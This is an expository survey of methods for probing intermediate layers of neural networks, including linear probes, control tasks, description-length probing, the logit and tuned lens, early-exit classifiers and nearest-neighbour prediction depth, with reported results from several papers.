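When Alain and Bengio introduced probes, they fitted a separate linear classifier at every layer of an image network. The labels were the classes the network was learning to recognise, and a softmax turned each probe's scores into class probabilities. Fitting minimises the cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$ over the examples, where $p$ is the probability the probe gives the correct class. The problem is convex, so every local minimum is also a global one and the score doesn't depend on the starting point. Alain and Bengio also blocked the gradient from the probe to the network, so fitting a probe cannot change the network's weights and researchers can attach probes while the network is still training.

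Their first network was a small one for MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. After training, the probes' test error fell at nearly every step through the network. Before training, with random weights, it also fell with depth, from 8% to 2%. The biggest improvement came at the first ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer can therefore make classes easier to separate without any training, so a probe's score means little unless it is compared with the score on an untrained copy.

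For ResNet-50 and the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they fitted a probe to the pooled activations at the input and after each of 16 blocks.

| Position | Numbers after pooling | Validation error, first to last block |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 0.99 |
| Blocks 1–3 | 256 | 0.94 to 0.88 |
| Blocks 4–7 | 512 | 0.87 to 0.76 |
| Blocks 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77 to 0.51 |
| Blocks 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41 to 0.31 |

The error rises only once, from 0.76 to 0.77 between blocks 7 and 8, where the network halves the height and width of the grid and doubles the number of channels. Pooling reduces each input picture to its average red, green and blue, so the 0.99 at the input is not the error of a linear classifier on raw pixels. Later probes also have more coordinates, but that can't be the main reason for the decline, because 0.53 of the total drop of 0.68 happens between blocks with the same number of channels.

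On Inception v3, the classifiers used 1,000 randomly chosen values from the activation at each position instead of pooling. After two weeks of training, the error again fell smoothly with depth. The comparison is a little uneven, since 1,000 values are a quarter of the activation at some positions and less than 1% at most others. Even so, the decline doesn't seem to depend on the method used to shrink the activation.

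Probes can also find faults. Alain and Bengio built a network of 128 fully connected layers for MNIST, far too deep to train in the ordinary way, and added a connection that carried the input past the first half. Judging by the loss, training now worked, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the first half. Neither the loss nor a glance at the weights, which weren't zero, would have exposed the problem.

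### Why separability rises while information falls

Probes improve with depth even though, as noted earlier, layers cannot add information. If $h_2$ depends on the input only through $h_1$, the data processing inequality gives

$$I(y; h_2) \le I(y; h_1),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable provides about another.

A four-point example shows how a layer can lose information and still make two classes easier to separate. Take the equally likely inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and let class A be the two with exactly one 1. No straight line separates A from B, and the best one gets three of the four right. Now add a layer with two ReLU units:

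$$u = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad v = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

The four inputs become (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). The quantity $u - 2v$ is 1 for both members of A and 0 for both members of B, so a linear readout now classifies all four inputs correctly. The layer has also merged (0, 1) with (1, 0), which reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5, but the lost half-bit only distinguished two inputs of the same class.

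The training loss of an ordinary image classifier directly rewards linear separability only at the last layer. Alain and Bengio regard the separability of earlier layers as a by-product, and they have no theory of why separability rises so regularly with depth.

### Random labels as a control

Some of what a probe gets right may come from its own weights. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, examined this on ELMo, an early language model that computes a vector for each word in its context. The probe had to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. It could do well just by recognising the word and recalling its usual tag, in which case it would have learned the grammar itself rather than read it from ELMo's vectors.

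Their control task isolates this strategy. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. If "cat" is given the tag "adverb", every "cat" is labelled an adverb. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
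|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer gains 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so nearly all the extra capacity goes into memorising. Dropout, a popular way to restrain such probes by zeroing random units during fitting, didn't help. The larger probe also often tagged singular names that end in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate cues for "name" and "plural" into a distinction of its own. They suggest treating a probe's results as a product of both its own ability to learn and the representations it is given, rather than as a direct measurement of those representations.

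The control also complicates comparisons between layers. The linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but it also learned random tags better from the first layer, at 71.2% against 65.2%. The first layer's small lead may therefore come from word identity. On a version of ELMo with untrained layers on top of the trained word vectors, the probe scored 96.3%, almost as high as on the second layer, but it also scored 75.7% on random tags.

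*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for removing the ambiguity of real language. In a control task, "love" is either a noun or a verb, never both, and the best possible classifier only memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when a random network replaced the trained one, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang's own results are consistent with this, since the same linear probe learned random tags with 65% to 76% accuracy depending on the layer. Selectivity is therefore a good way to choose between probes on the same activations but a less reliable way to choose between layers. It is still used, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

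### Counting the effort in bits

Two probes with the same accuracy may need very different amounts of data to reach it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this by the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a label given 50% takes 1 bit and a label given 99% takes 0.0145 bits.

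The receiver doesn't have the probe, so the code has to pay for that as well. In the online version, the sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels without any probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ classes. Both sides fit the same probe to these labels, and the sender uses it to encode the next batch. They then refit on everything sent so far and continue. With $S$ batches in all, the total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

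where $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights after $t_i$ labels. If a few examples suffice to find the rule, the later batches are cheap and the total is small.

Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tags, using a probe with two hidden layers. Each cell gives the value for the real tags first and the value for the random tags second.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Code length in kilobits |
|---|---|---|
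| Word vectors | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| First | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| Second | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

Sending the real tags without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits. On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but sending the random tags took nearly twice as many bits. Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Changing the random seed reversed the ranking of the first and second layers by accuracy, but not by code length.

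The two methods rank the layers differently. The real tags have a shorter code at the first layer, but selectivity is higher at the second. Selectivity rises because random tags become much harder to learn at the second layer, while real tags become only slightly harder. The code length for the real tags is the more direct measure of how easily a readout can identify parts of speech at each layer.

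Code length also shows the effect of training more clearly than accuracy does. On another collection of text, ELMo with random weights above the word vectors reached 95.7% accuracy on part-of-speech tags, against 97.8% for the trained version, but the random version's code was 53% longer.

### Floors and ceilings

Sometimes the input gives the answer away before the network has done anything with it. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe score $s$ with two reference points. The floor is the score of a classifier that sees only a simple description of the input, such as counts of short letter sequences. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could get from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the probe recovers the fraction

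$$U = \frac{s - s_{\text{floor}}}{s_{\text{ceiling}} - s_{\text{floor}}}.$$

One of Garg's cases is a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, in which players flip each other's discs. Earlier researchers had probed its activations for the state of each square. A classifier based on who placed each disc, without accounting for flips, gets 80% of squares right. A linear probe for "black, white or empty" got 74%, which is below this floor and gives $U = -0.30$. A linear probe for "mine, theirs or empty", relative to the player about to move, got 99% and recovered 92% of the headroom.

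The four-point example explains how the choice of labels can matter so much. Whether a disc is black depends on whether it is "mine" and on whose turn it is, in the same either-but-not-both pattern that no linear boundary can separate. The network represented the board state linearly, but a linear probe could find it only when discs were labelled by whether they were "mine" instead of by colour.

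Other published results look weaker when compared with a text-only baseline. Probes on a chat model identified users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94% to 98% accuracy, but a classifier on the text of the conversations reached 92% to 98%, because the conversations came from role-play designed to reveal these attributes. The probes are accurate, but their accuracy is no evidence that the model infers anything about its users beyond what the words make obvious. Someone who only wants the label could classify the text directly.

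Reference points can also change the meaning of a falling score. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies and probed them for a quantity they needed for this task. On shifted data, the probe's $R^2$, the share of the quantity's variance that it explains, fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The score fell because the new data contained less to recover, not because the representation was worse. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the fraction of the range between them that the probe recovered rose from 78% to 82%.

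The method's weak point is that somebody has to choose the floor, and a richer description of the input raises it. The exact ceiling is also rarely known outside constructed tasks. Garg set the ceiling to 1 for most of the language-model probes, which can only make $U$ too low.

### Earlier layers when the data change

Alain and Bengio found that their probes did best at the end of the network, but they fitted and tested them on the same kind of images. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) fitted linear probes at each layer of frozen image networks and tested them on shifted data. They use "last layer" to mean the activation that feeds the network's own final classifier.

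Three of their nine datasets test how well a probe copes with groups that are rare in the training data. In Waterbirds, for example, water birds mostly appear against water and land birds against land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, few of the blond people are men. The score is the accuracy on whichever group does worst, such as blond men. These probes saw only the original training data:

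| Dataset | Last layer | Best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8% | 46.0% |

A last-layer probe can fail here either because the layer has lost the relevant information or because the probe uses the wrong part of it. Fitting the probes to plenty of shifted data distinguishes the two cases. On Waterbirds, the last layer then reached 93.9% and the layer before it 94.0%, so the last layer had the information, and the probe fitted to the original data had put its weight on directions that fail for the rare groups. The fitted optimum in the two-Gaussian example failed in the same way when the gap changed in the coordinate it relied on most. On MultiCelebA, the best earlier layer led the last layer by 27 points with at most 3% of the shifted data and still led by 6.3 points with plenty of it, so there the last layer had made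 the classes harder to separate.

Uselis and Oh also compared distances and found that, for rare groups, the mismatch between test images and training images of the same group was much larger at the last layer than at earlier ones. They suggest that the network may have memorised its few rare training examples, which would place those examples differently from new images of the same group.

The gains were smaller for other kinds of shift, at 1 to 5 points for noisy images and 0.3 to 2 points for changes of style. Vision transformers gained little. With plenty of shifted data, their best earlier layer was more accurate than the last by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two datasets and less accurate by 0.2 points on a third. Uselis and Oh chose the best layer in the table above using labelled images from the shifted data, which somebody facing an unexpected shift wouldn't have. Moving back one layer,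 which doesn't require those labels, would still have helped. On Waterbirds it gives 86.7%, most of the available gain.

Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024), in *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, fine-tuned six image networks on 15 classes and measured how well each layer separated five classes the networks had never seen. The best layer was an early or middle one in some architectures and the last in others. Clustering, nearest neighbours and linear probes usually gave the same best layer, so the pattern isn't specific to linear readouts.

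### Borrowing the output weights

All these probes need labels. The logit lens needs none, because it reuses the model's own output matrix, $W_U$:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\,W_U,$$

where LayerNorm brings the activation to a standard scale. At an earlier layer, this amounts to assuming that all later layers add nothing to the running vector.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens can fail badly. They averaged the lens's predictions and the model's final outputs over many texts, then compared the two averages. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the averages differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of two separate models, one about 75 times larger than the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits. In two other models, the lens's top prediction was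 often just the last token the model had read.

The correction in their tuned lens has two parts:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The vector $b_\ell$ approximates what later layers add on average, and the matrix $A_\ell$ converts the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer. Because a tuned lens is fitted to the model's final output, it measures how close a layer is to that output, whether or not the output is correct. A correction fitted at one layer usually works at neighbouring layers too, with a modest loss, so the coordinates change gradually with depth.

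### Right in the middle, wrong at the output

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, attached linear classifiers at six depths of frozen image networks. On a 200-class test, VGG-16 classified 59% of the images correctly, but for 75% of them, at least one of the six classifiers or the network's final output was right. Across all the networks and tasks, up to half of the errors were on images that an earlier classifier had labelled correctly.

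An accuracy of 75% is not achievable in practice, because choosing correctly among the seven answers requires the true label, and some of the seven will be right by chance. A usable rule is to take the answer of the first classifier whose confidence is high enough, which raised VGG-16's accuracy from 58.6% to 60.4%. The rule misses most of the lost answers because their average confidence was about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct predictions.

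The effect is much larger when somebody has tampered with the network. Kaya and colleagues trained a VGG-16 with a backdoor that makes it label pictures with a small white square in the corner as "dog". On these pictures, the fourth classifier was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the output 12%. Stopping at the first confident classifier brought accuracy back to 84%.

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) found a similar pattern in language models. They gave each model a prompt with up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, with all the labels consistently swapped, and used the logit lens to track its answer through the layers. Accuracy was about the same as with correct examples up to a certain depth, then fell. Averaged over 14 tasks, the full GPT-J model gave the true label 37.4% of the time, and a version with every layer after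 the 16th switched off gave it 47.7%. With correct examples, switching those layers off lowered accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points.

The late layers lower accuracy mostly through attention. Switching off only the late attention blocks gave 47.6% accuracy, while switching off only the late MLPs gave 38.0%. Since attention brings in information from other tokens, the late layers were probably copying labels from the examples. Dropping late layers helped much less in two other models, improving accuracy by 2.7 and 0.9 points, with standard errors of about 1.5 on each accuracy. Following a consistent relabelling in the prompt is also arguably correct, so the early layers are right only if the goal is to predict the true label.

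### Information that the output weights miss

An output can also be wrong because the output weights don't pick up what the last activation contains. A token's score is the product $h \cdot w_v$ of the last activation and that token's output weights. If training changes the activation from $h$ to $h'$ and the weights from $w_v$ to $w'_v$, the score changes by

$$h' \cdot w'_v - h \cdot w_v = (h' - h) \cdot w'_v + h \cdot (w'_v - w_v).$$

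The first term reflects the change in the activation, and the second reflects the change in the output weights. A model may therefore start to answer correctly because its activations have improved, its output weights have improved, or both.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, separated these causes in Pythia, a family of language models with public snapshots from throughout training. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is". About 0.4% of the way through training, a logistic regression on the last activation of the 6.9-billion-parameter model could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly, while a probe that saw only the words of the prompt stayed near chance. The model's own choice of verb was still at chance, as was the choice produced by combining these activations with the output weights of any other intermediate snapshot.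 The activations separated singular from plural along some direction, but the difference between the two verbs' output weights didn't yet point that way.

To test whether the output weights determine when the gap between a probe and the output closes, He and colleagues trained small models that differed only in how fast these weights learn. The gap closed by step 1,024 at the normal speed and at four times that speed, and by step 2,048 at a quarter of the normal speed. The final losses were almost the same. This supports a causal role for the output weights, but each setting was run only once. The models also had only 31 million parameters, and the output weights made up 42% of them, compared with about 10% in a Pythia model with a billion parameters.

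On several tasks, the gap closes as training continues, but it was still wide in the fully trained models that Ding and Zhang tested on questions about cause and effect.

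## Nearest neighbours at every layer

Unlike a linear readout, which needs only its weights once trained, a nearest-neighbour readout keeps its labelled training examples, so anyone who doubts a result can look up the examples behind it. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) applies this idea in a classifier that searches for neighbours at every layer of a trained image network and measures how well their labels support each possible answer.

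### Pooling the neighbours of all layers

The method first runs every training image through the network and stores its activation at each layer together with its label. For a new input $x$, it finds the $k$ stored activations with the highest cosine similarity at each layer and pools the labels from all layers. The nonconformity of $x$ with class $j$ is the number of pooled labels that differ from $j$:

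$$\alpha(x,j) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \#\{\,i \in N_\ell(x) : y_i \ne j\,\},$$

where $N_\ell(x)$ is the set of $k$ neighbours at layer $\ell$ and $y_i$ is the label of example $i$.

A raw count is hard to interpret, because 40 dissenting labels might be normal for blurry photographs and alarming for neat digits. Papernot and McDaniel therefore set aside a calibration set of $n$ labelled images that the network didn't train on and the method doesn't store. For each calibration image $c$, they compute the nonconformity $\alpha_c$ with its true class. The p-value of class $j$ is the share of calibration images that fit their own class no better than $x$ fits $j$:

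$$p_j(x) = \frac{\#\{\,c : \alpha_c \ge \alpha(x,j)\,\}}{n}.$$

The method predicts the class with the largest p-value. That p-value is the prediction's credibility, and one minus the second-largest p-value is its confidence.

Take a made-up network with three layers and three classes, and let $k$ be 5. The neighbours of a new image are two cats, two dogs and a lorry at layer 1, four cats and a dog at layer 2, and five cats at layer 3. Of the 15 labels, 4 differ from "cat", 12 from "dog" and 14 from "lorry". Suppose ten calibration images have nonconformities of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9 and 13. Four of these are at least 4, one is at least 12 and none is at least 14, so the p-values are 0.4 for "cat", 0.1 for "dog" and 0 for "lorry". The prediction is "cat", with a credibility of 0.4 and a confidence of 0.9.

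A second image has a pool of six dogs, five cats and four lorries. Its nonconformities are 9, 10 and 11, which give p-values of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The prediction is "dog". The confidence is again 0.9 because the runner-up has little support, but the credibility is only 0.2 because "dog" has little support too.

The nonconformity of a class is the size of the pool minus the votes for that class, so the class with the most votes over all layers wins. Calibration can change the winner only by producing ties. Otherwise, it affects only the two scores attached to the prediction.

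Papernot and McDaniel used 75 neighbours per layer and calibration sets of 750 or 850 images. Accuracy was nearly the same as the network's own, at 99.1% against the network's 99.2% on MNIST digits, 90.9% against 90.6% on photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset), and 93.6% against 93.4% on traffic signs.

### What a low credibility means

The differences were larger on images unlike the training data. For each test, the table gives the average credibility and the average softmax probability the network assigned to its answer.

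| Training data | Test data | Credibility | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Letters in computer fonts | 6% | 33% |
| MNIST digits | Digits rotated by 45° | 9% | 31% |
| House numbers | Animals and vehicles | 15% | 52% |
| House numbers | House numbers rotated by 45° | 18% | 33% |

The two columns are on different scales, so credibility's lower numbers don't by themselves make it the better detector. Its advantage is that a limit on its false-alarm rate is known in advance. If a new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, its nonconformity with its true class is equally likely to take any rank among theirs. The true class therefore has a p-value of 5% or less in about 5% of cases. Credibility is never smaller than that p-value, so an alarm set at 5% credibility goes off for at most about 5% of ordinary images. The averages in the table don't show how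 many unusual images it would catch.

Credibility is a p-value, not the probability that the answer is right, so it doesn't have to track accuracy. Many correct answers will have a credibility well below 1. On ordinary test images, the softmax probabilities tracked accuracy more closely than credibility did.

Papernot and McDaniel also tested the method on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to fool the network. Against one attack, the network's accuracy on the three datasets was between 0.7% and 4.7%, while the neighbour method still classified 74.5% to 94.4% of the images correctly. Most of the neighbours at early layers still came from the original class. Against another attack, the method classified only 13.6% to 17.9% correctly, though its predictions usually had low credibility.

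Papernot and McDaniel then attacked the neighbour search itself by altering an image until its first-layer activation resembled that of an image from another class. This succeeded for 19.6% of MNIST digits and 70.0% of house numbers. They point out that the altered images often look ambiguous or wrong to people too. The attack targeted only one layer, so a more thorough attack might succeed more often.

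The neighbours can also help explain a mistake. A network trained on ImageNet classified a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". At the last hidden layer, the ten nearest training images in that class showed seven Black and three white players, often with a ball in the air. Cropping out the football changed the prediction to "racket", and the neighbours were then white tennis players on grass. Papernot and McDaniel concluded that the ball had probably contributed to the first prediction, alongside any effect of skin colour.

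This method still serves as a point of comparison. *DANCE* (2026), a paper on giving classifiers reliable uncertainty estimates, tests a version that searches one layer, again with 75 neighbours.

### Neighbours in text classifiers

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, applied the method to text. They used LSTMs and convolutional networks, which predate transformers, and reduced each text to one fixed-size vector per layer. On five tasks, including classifying the sentiment of film reviews and the topic of questions, replacing the softmax with neighbours changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. On a sixth task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 81.2% to 81.0%.

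Wallace and colleagues wanted to find which words matter to a prediction. The usual test deletes one word at a time and records how far the softmax probability falls. They instead recorded the fall in conformity, the share of neighbours that have the predicted class. In film reviews averaging 20 words, their test marked 3.7 words per review as important, compared with 5.8 for the softmax test.

They also inserted "terribly" into 66 positive reviews, in phrases such as "terribly impressive". On average, the softmax test ranked the word 1.7th among those counting against a positive verdict, while the conformity test ranked it 7.9th. The softmax test appears to react to the word's usual meaning even when the context reverses it.

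The list may be shorter partly because votes are coarse. Deleting a word has no effect unless it changes the labels among the neighbours. In reviews that express the same opinion several times, the conformity test sometimes marked no word as important. The neighbours were also less helpful than in images. Wallace and colleagues found no training texts that a person would recognise as an explanation, either for film reviews or for pairs of sentences.

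### The layer at which the vote settles

Keeping each layer's vote separate shows where the neighbours start to agree with the network, which pooling the layers hides. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) did this in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, and defined an input's prediction depth as the earliest layer from which every vote matches the network's final class. They took votes among the 30 nearest neighbours on the raw input, at points throughout the network and after the softmax.

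Suppose a network classifies three images as "plane", and there are seven votes, numbered from 0 (the raw input) to 6 (the softmax).

| Image | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | plane | plane | plane | plane | plane | plane | plane | 0 |
| Y | bird | plane | bird | plane | plane | plane | plane | 3 |
| Z | plane | plane | plane | plane | plane | bird | plane | 6 |

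Depth is measured against the network's own answer, so an image can have a depth of 0 and still be misclassified. The depth is undefined if the vote after the softmax differs from the network's answer, which happened for fewer than one image in 10,000.

Baldock and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and VGG16, and a network with seven fully connected hidden layers. They used four datasets, which were images of house numbers, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs from 10 and 100 classes). For each of the 12 combinations of architecture and dataset, they trained 250 models, holding out a different random tenth of the training images each time. About 25 models therefore never trained on a given image, so the researchers could measure its depth both in models that had trained on it and in models that had not.

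Average depth was lowest for clothing, followed by house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which matches the intuitive order of difficulty. Individual images also had similar depths in different models, especially in the two convolutional networks.

### What goes with a low depth

Images with a low depth nearly always received the same answer from every model that hadn't trained on them. As average depth rose, the lowest level of agreement fell roughly linearly. Some images with a low depth got the same wrong answer from nearly every model, such as birds in flight against a blue sky, which looked like aeroplanes. Still, answers with a lower depth were right more often.

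In that comparison, depth and agreement came from the same models. Baldock and colleagues also measured depth in one ResNet18 and agreement among 24 others, and the relation held. Depth measured in a single model can therefore indicate how much an answer depends on chance differences in training.

Models also learned low-depth images earlier in training. Baldock and colleagues counted an image as learned at the training step after which the model's answer no longer changed, the same rule they had applied to layers.

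Depth was also related to two margins that differ from the readout margins defined earlier. The output margin is the gap between the network's two highest class scores, and the input margin is the smallest change to the image that would alter the network's answer. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, depth correlated at −0.70 with the logarithm of the output margin and at −0.69 with the logarithm of the input margin.

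To test the link with the output margin, Baldock and colleagues trained VGG16 to tell horses from deer using very small training steps and a loss that stops increasing the margin once an answer is right. The average output margin fell from 16 to 0.0002, and the two classes separated only in the last layers. Accuracy also fell, from 87.6% to 69.5%, so poorer learning in general could explain the late separation.

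Some images had a high depth when they were new to the model but a low one when it had trained on them, typically because they resembled both their own class and another. For the 100 most extreme cases in CIFAR-10, the neighbour vote at layer 4 was right 98% of the time and the full network 25%. This shows that later layers can turn a right answer into a wrong one, as Kaya and colleagues found with linear readouts. The layer 4 vote can't be used to correct the network in these cases, however, because finding the images requires training on them with their true labels.

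The relation between depth and errors looks weaker in language models than in image networks. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, measured prediction depth in five models on multiple-choice questions, using the tuned lens instead of neighbours. Wrong answers tended to settle later, but right and wrong answers mostly settled at similar layers. The correlation between depth and errors was positive in 81 of 85 combinations of model and test, but exceeded 0.3 in only 27. The readout may account for some of the difference from image networks, since fitting a tuned lens pulls every layer's result towards the final output.

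Other papers compare whole tasks by their average depth. For instance, *Sample Selection via Contrastive Fragmentation for Noisy Label Regression* (2025) compares ways of training a feature extractor on mislabelled data by the average depth each produces.

### Why neighbours and not a fitted boundary

Baldock and colleagues considered using logistic regression to define depth. On CIFAR-10, however, logistic regression separated the entire training set after VGG16's first convolution, while nearest-neighbour accuracy stayed lower until the classes had formed clusters. Nearly every training image that the network classified correctly would therefore have had a very low depth under logistic regression. Given Cover's count, such a perfect fit to the training images is no evidence that the network had already sorted the classes.

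The objection applies only to examples used to fit the readout. For new inputs, the two kinds of readout can perform equally well. *DNN or k-NN* (Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro, 2018) compared a vote of 30 neighbours with logistic regression and a support vector machine, using three architectures on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At the activation just before the final layer, all three readouts were about as accurate on test images as the network. In the deeper networks, the neighbour vote also gave the same answer as the network for nearly every image.

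These findings are compatible, because Baldock and colleagues based their choice on training images at an early layer, while Cohen and colleagues found the closest match on test images near the output. Equally accurate readouts can also give different depths. Two readouts that are each right 90% of the time at some layer can disagree on up to 20% of the images, and an image's depth depends on how the readout classifies that particular image.

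The two groups also found similar effects of wrong labels. When Cohen and colleagues trained a network on entirely random labels, the readouts could recover these labels only from the last layers. Baldock and colleagues assigned random labels to 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images. At early layers of VGG16, the vote tended to put these images in their original class, and later layers moved them to their randomly assigned class.

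The voting rule explains part of this result. If a layer groups images only by what they show, about 64% of a mislabelled cat image's neighbours will have the label "cat", including random labels that happen to be right, and each of the other nine classes will have about 4%. The majority is then "cat" even though the network has not detected the error. The voting rule does not explain the movement to the wrong class in later layers, which does suggest memorisation.

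### One late disagreement

Image Z in the example has the right class in six of its seven votes and image Y in five, yet Z's depth is 6 and Y's is 3, because after a late disagreement the earlier agreement no longer counts. If each of ten later votes had an independent 2% chance of a stray disagreement, 18% of inputs would get too high a depth. Votes at neighbouring layers aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide.

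In *When Does Depth Help?*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured how common such detours are in TabPFN-3, a transformer that classifies rows of a table by comparing them with labelled rows in its input. Across 272 datasets, they applied the model's own final step at each of 24 layers. This step is a kind of neighbour vote that adds up the labels of the labelled rows, weighted by a learned similarity. The model's answer had settled by the tenth layer for 72.2% of inputs. For another 15.8%, it left the final class and later returned. The depth at which the answer settles can't by itself distinguish these inputs from ones that first reached their final class late.

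Reusing the final step at every layer can also make an answer seem to settle later than necessary. At the third layer, the reused step was right 80.4% of the time, whereas a readout fitted to that layer was right 82.2%. Gong and colleagues also stress that this kind of depth is retrospective. One has to run the whole network to learn its final answer, so a system can't use this depth to decide when to stop early.

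A measure that tolerated occasional disagreement would be more stable. One could take the first layer after which, say, 90% of the votes match the final class, or report the share of matching votes along with the depth. Either choice adds a threshold that needs justification.

### Votes and distances

Prediction depth treats a vote of 30 to 0 the same as one of 16 to 14. With ten classes, a class can win with as few as four of the 30 votes. When the vote is close, a small change in the activation can change the winning class, and therefore the depth, even though the neighbourhood is almost the same.

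A graded alternative to prediction depth is the share of neighbours whose labels differ from the network's answer. In *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova (2025) present a visual tool that shows this share at every layer alongside prediction depth. They tried it on a VGG16 and the CIFAR-10 test images, each of which has 51 human labels that show how difficult people find it. One truck without its cab had a very low prediction depth even though the network had firmly misclassified it as a ship. Some cats had a high share of disagreement because most of their neighbours at the inner layers were labelled "cat" while the network's answer was another class.

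Even the exact share of votes doesn't show how far away the neighbours are. An input unlike anything in the training data still has 30 nearest neighbours, and if all of them are ships, it would have a depth of 0 and high credibility. Measuring distance can expose such a case. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses a rule that scales activations to length 1, measures the distance from a new input to its $k$-th nearest stored example, and raises an alarm if this distance is larger than nearly all those measured for the reference examples.

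That distance ignores labels, so it can detect an unusual input but not classify it. The distance margin defined earlier can classify inputs and changes smoothly with the activation, but it is biased towards the class with more stored examples. The margin can also be large for an input that is far from both classes, so the smaller of its two average distances is worth keeping too.

### Self-matches

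A stored training example is its own nearest neighbour at every layer, at distance zero. With $k = 1$, the vote would always return its own label, and every training image that the network classifies correctly would have a depth of 0. With $k = 30$, the self-match is only one of 30 votes, but it can change the gap between two classes by up to two votes, because it adds one for the example's own class and can displace a neighbour from the other. Baldock and colleagues don't state whether they excluded self-matches. Including them should have little effect on most training depths, but it could matter where the vote is close.

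Counting an example as its own neighbour, at distance 0, distorts a distance margin more. Suppose that all other examples of both classes are at a distance of about 1, as can happen in high dimensions. With 30 neighbours per class, the self-match lowers the average distance to the example's own class to 0.967. The margin is then 0.033 in favour of the correct class, even at a layer that contains no information about the class.

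The remedy is to search for $k+1$ neighbours and discard the example itself. Near-copies of the example should be discarded too. Even then, training examples may lie closer to their class than new examples would, because the network's weights were fitted to them. Papernot and McDaniel's separate calibration set avoids both problems. If the calibration images were among the stored ones, each would be its own nearest neighbour at every layer, so their nonconformities would be too low and ordinary new images would look suspicious.

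### Storage and search

Storing the activations of every training example takes a lot of space. In a middle block of ResNet-50, the unpooled activation for one image has 200,704 numbers and takes 0.8 megabytes at four bytes per number. The roughly 1.28 million training images of ImageNet therefore need about one terabyte for a single layer. Pooling reduces this to about 5 gigabytes. The 1,000 class means of the pooled activations need only 4 megabytes, as do the weights of a linear readout.

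Searching is also slow. Comparing one new image with all the pooled activations takes about 1.3 billion multiplications per layer. Papernot and McDaniel avoided a full search by using locality-sensitive hashing, which assigns vectors to buckets so that similar ones tend to share a bucket. They then compared the new activation only with those in its own bucket, which can miss some of the true neighbours. Wallace and colleagues used a tree that divides the space into regions, which is slower but gives exact results. Meng and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions and used an approximate search.

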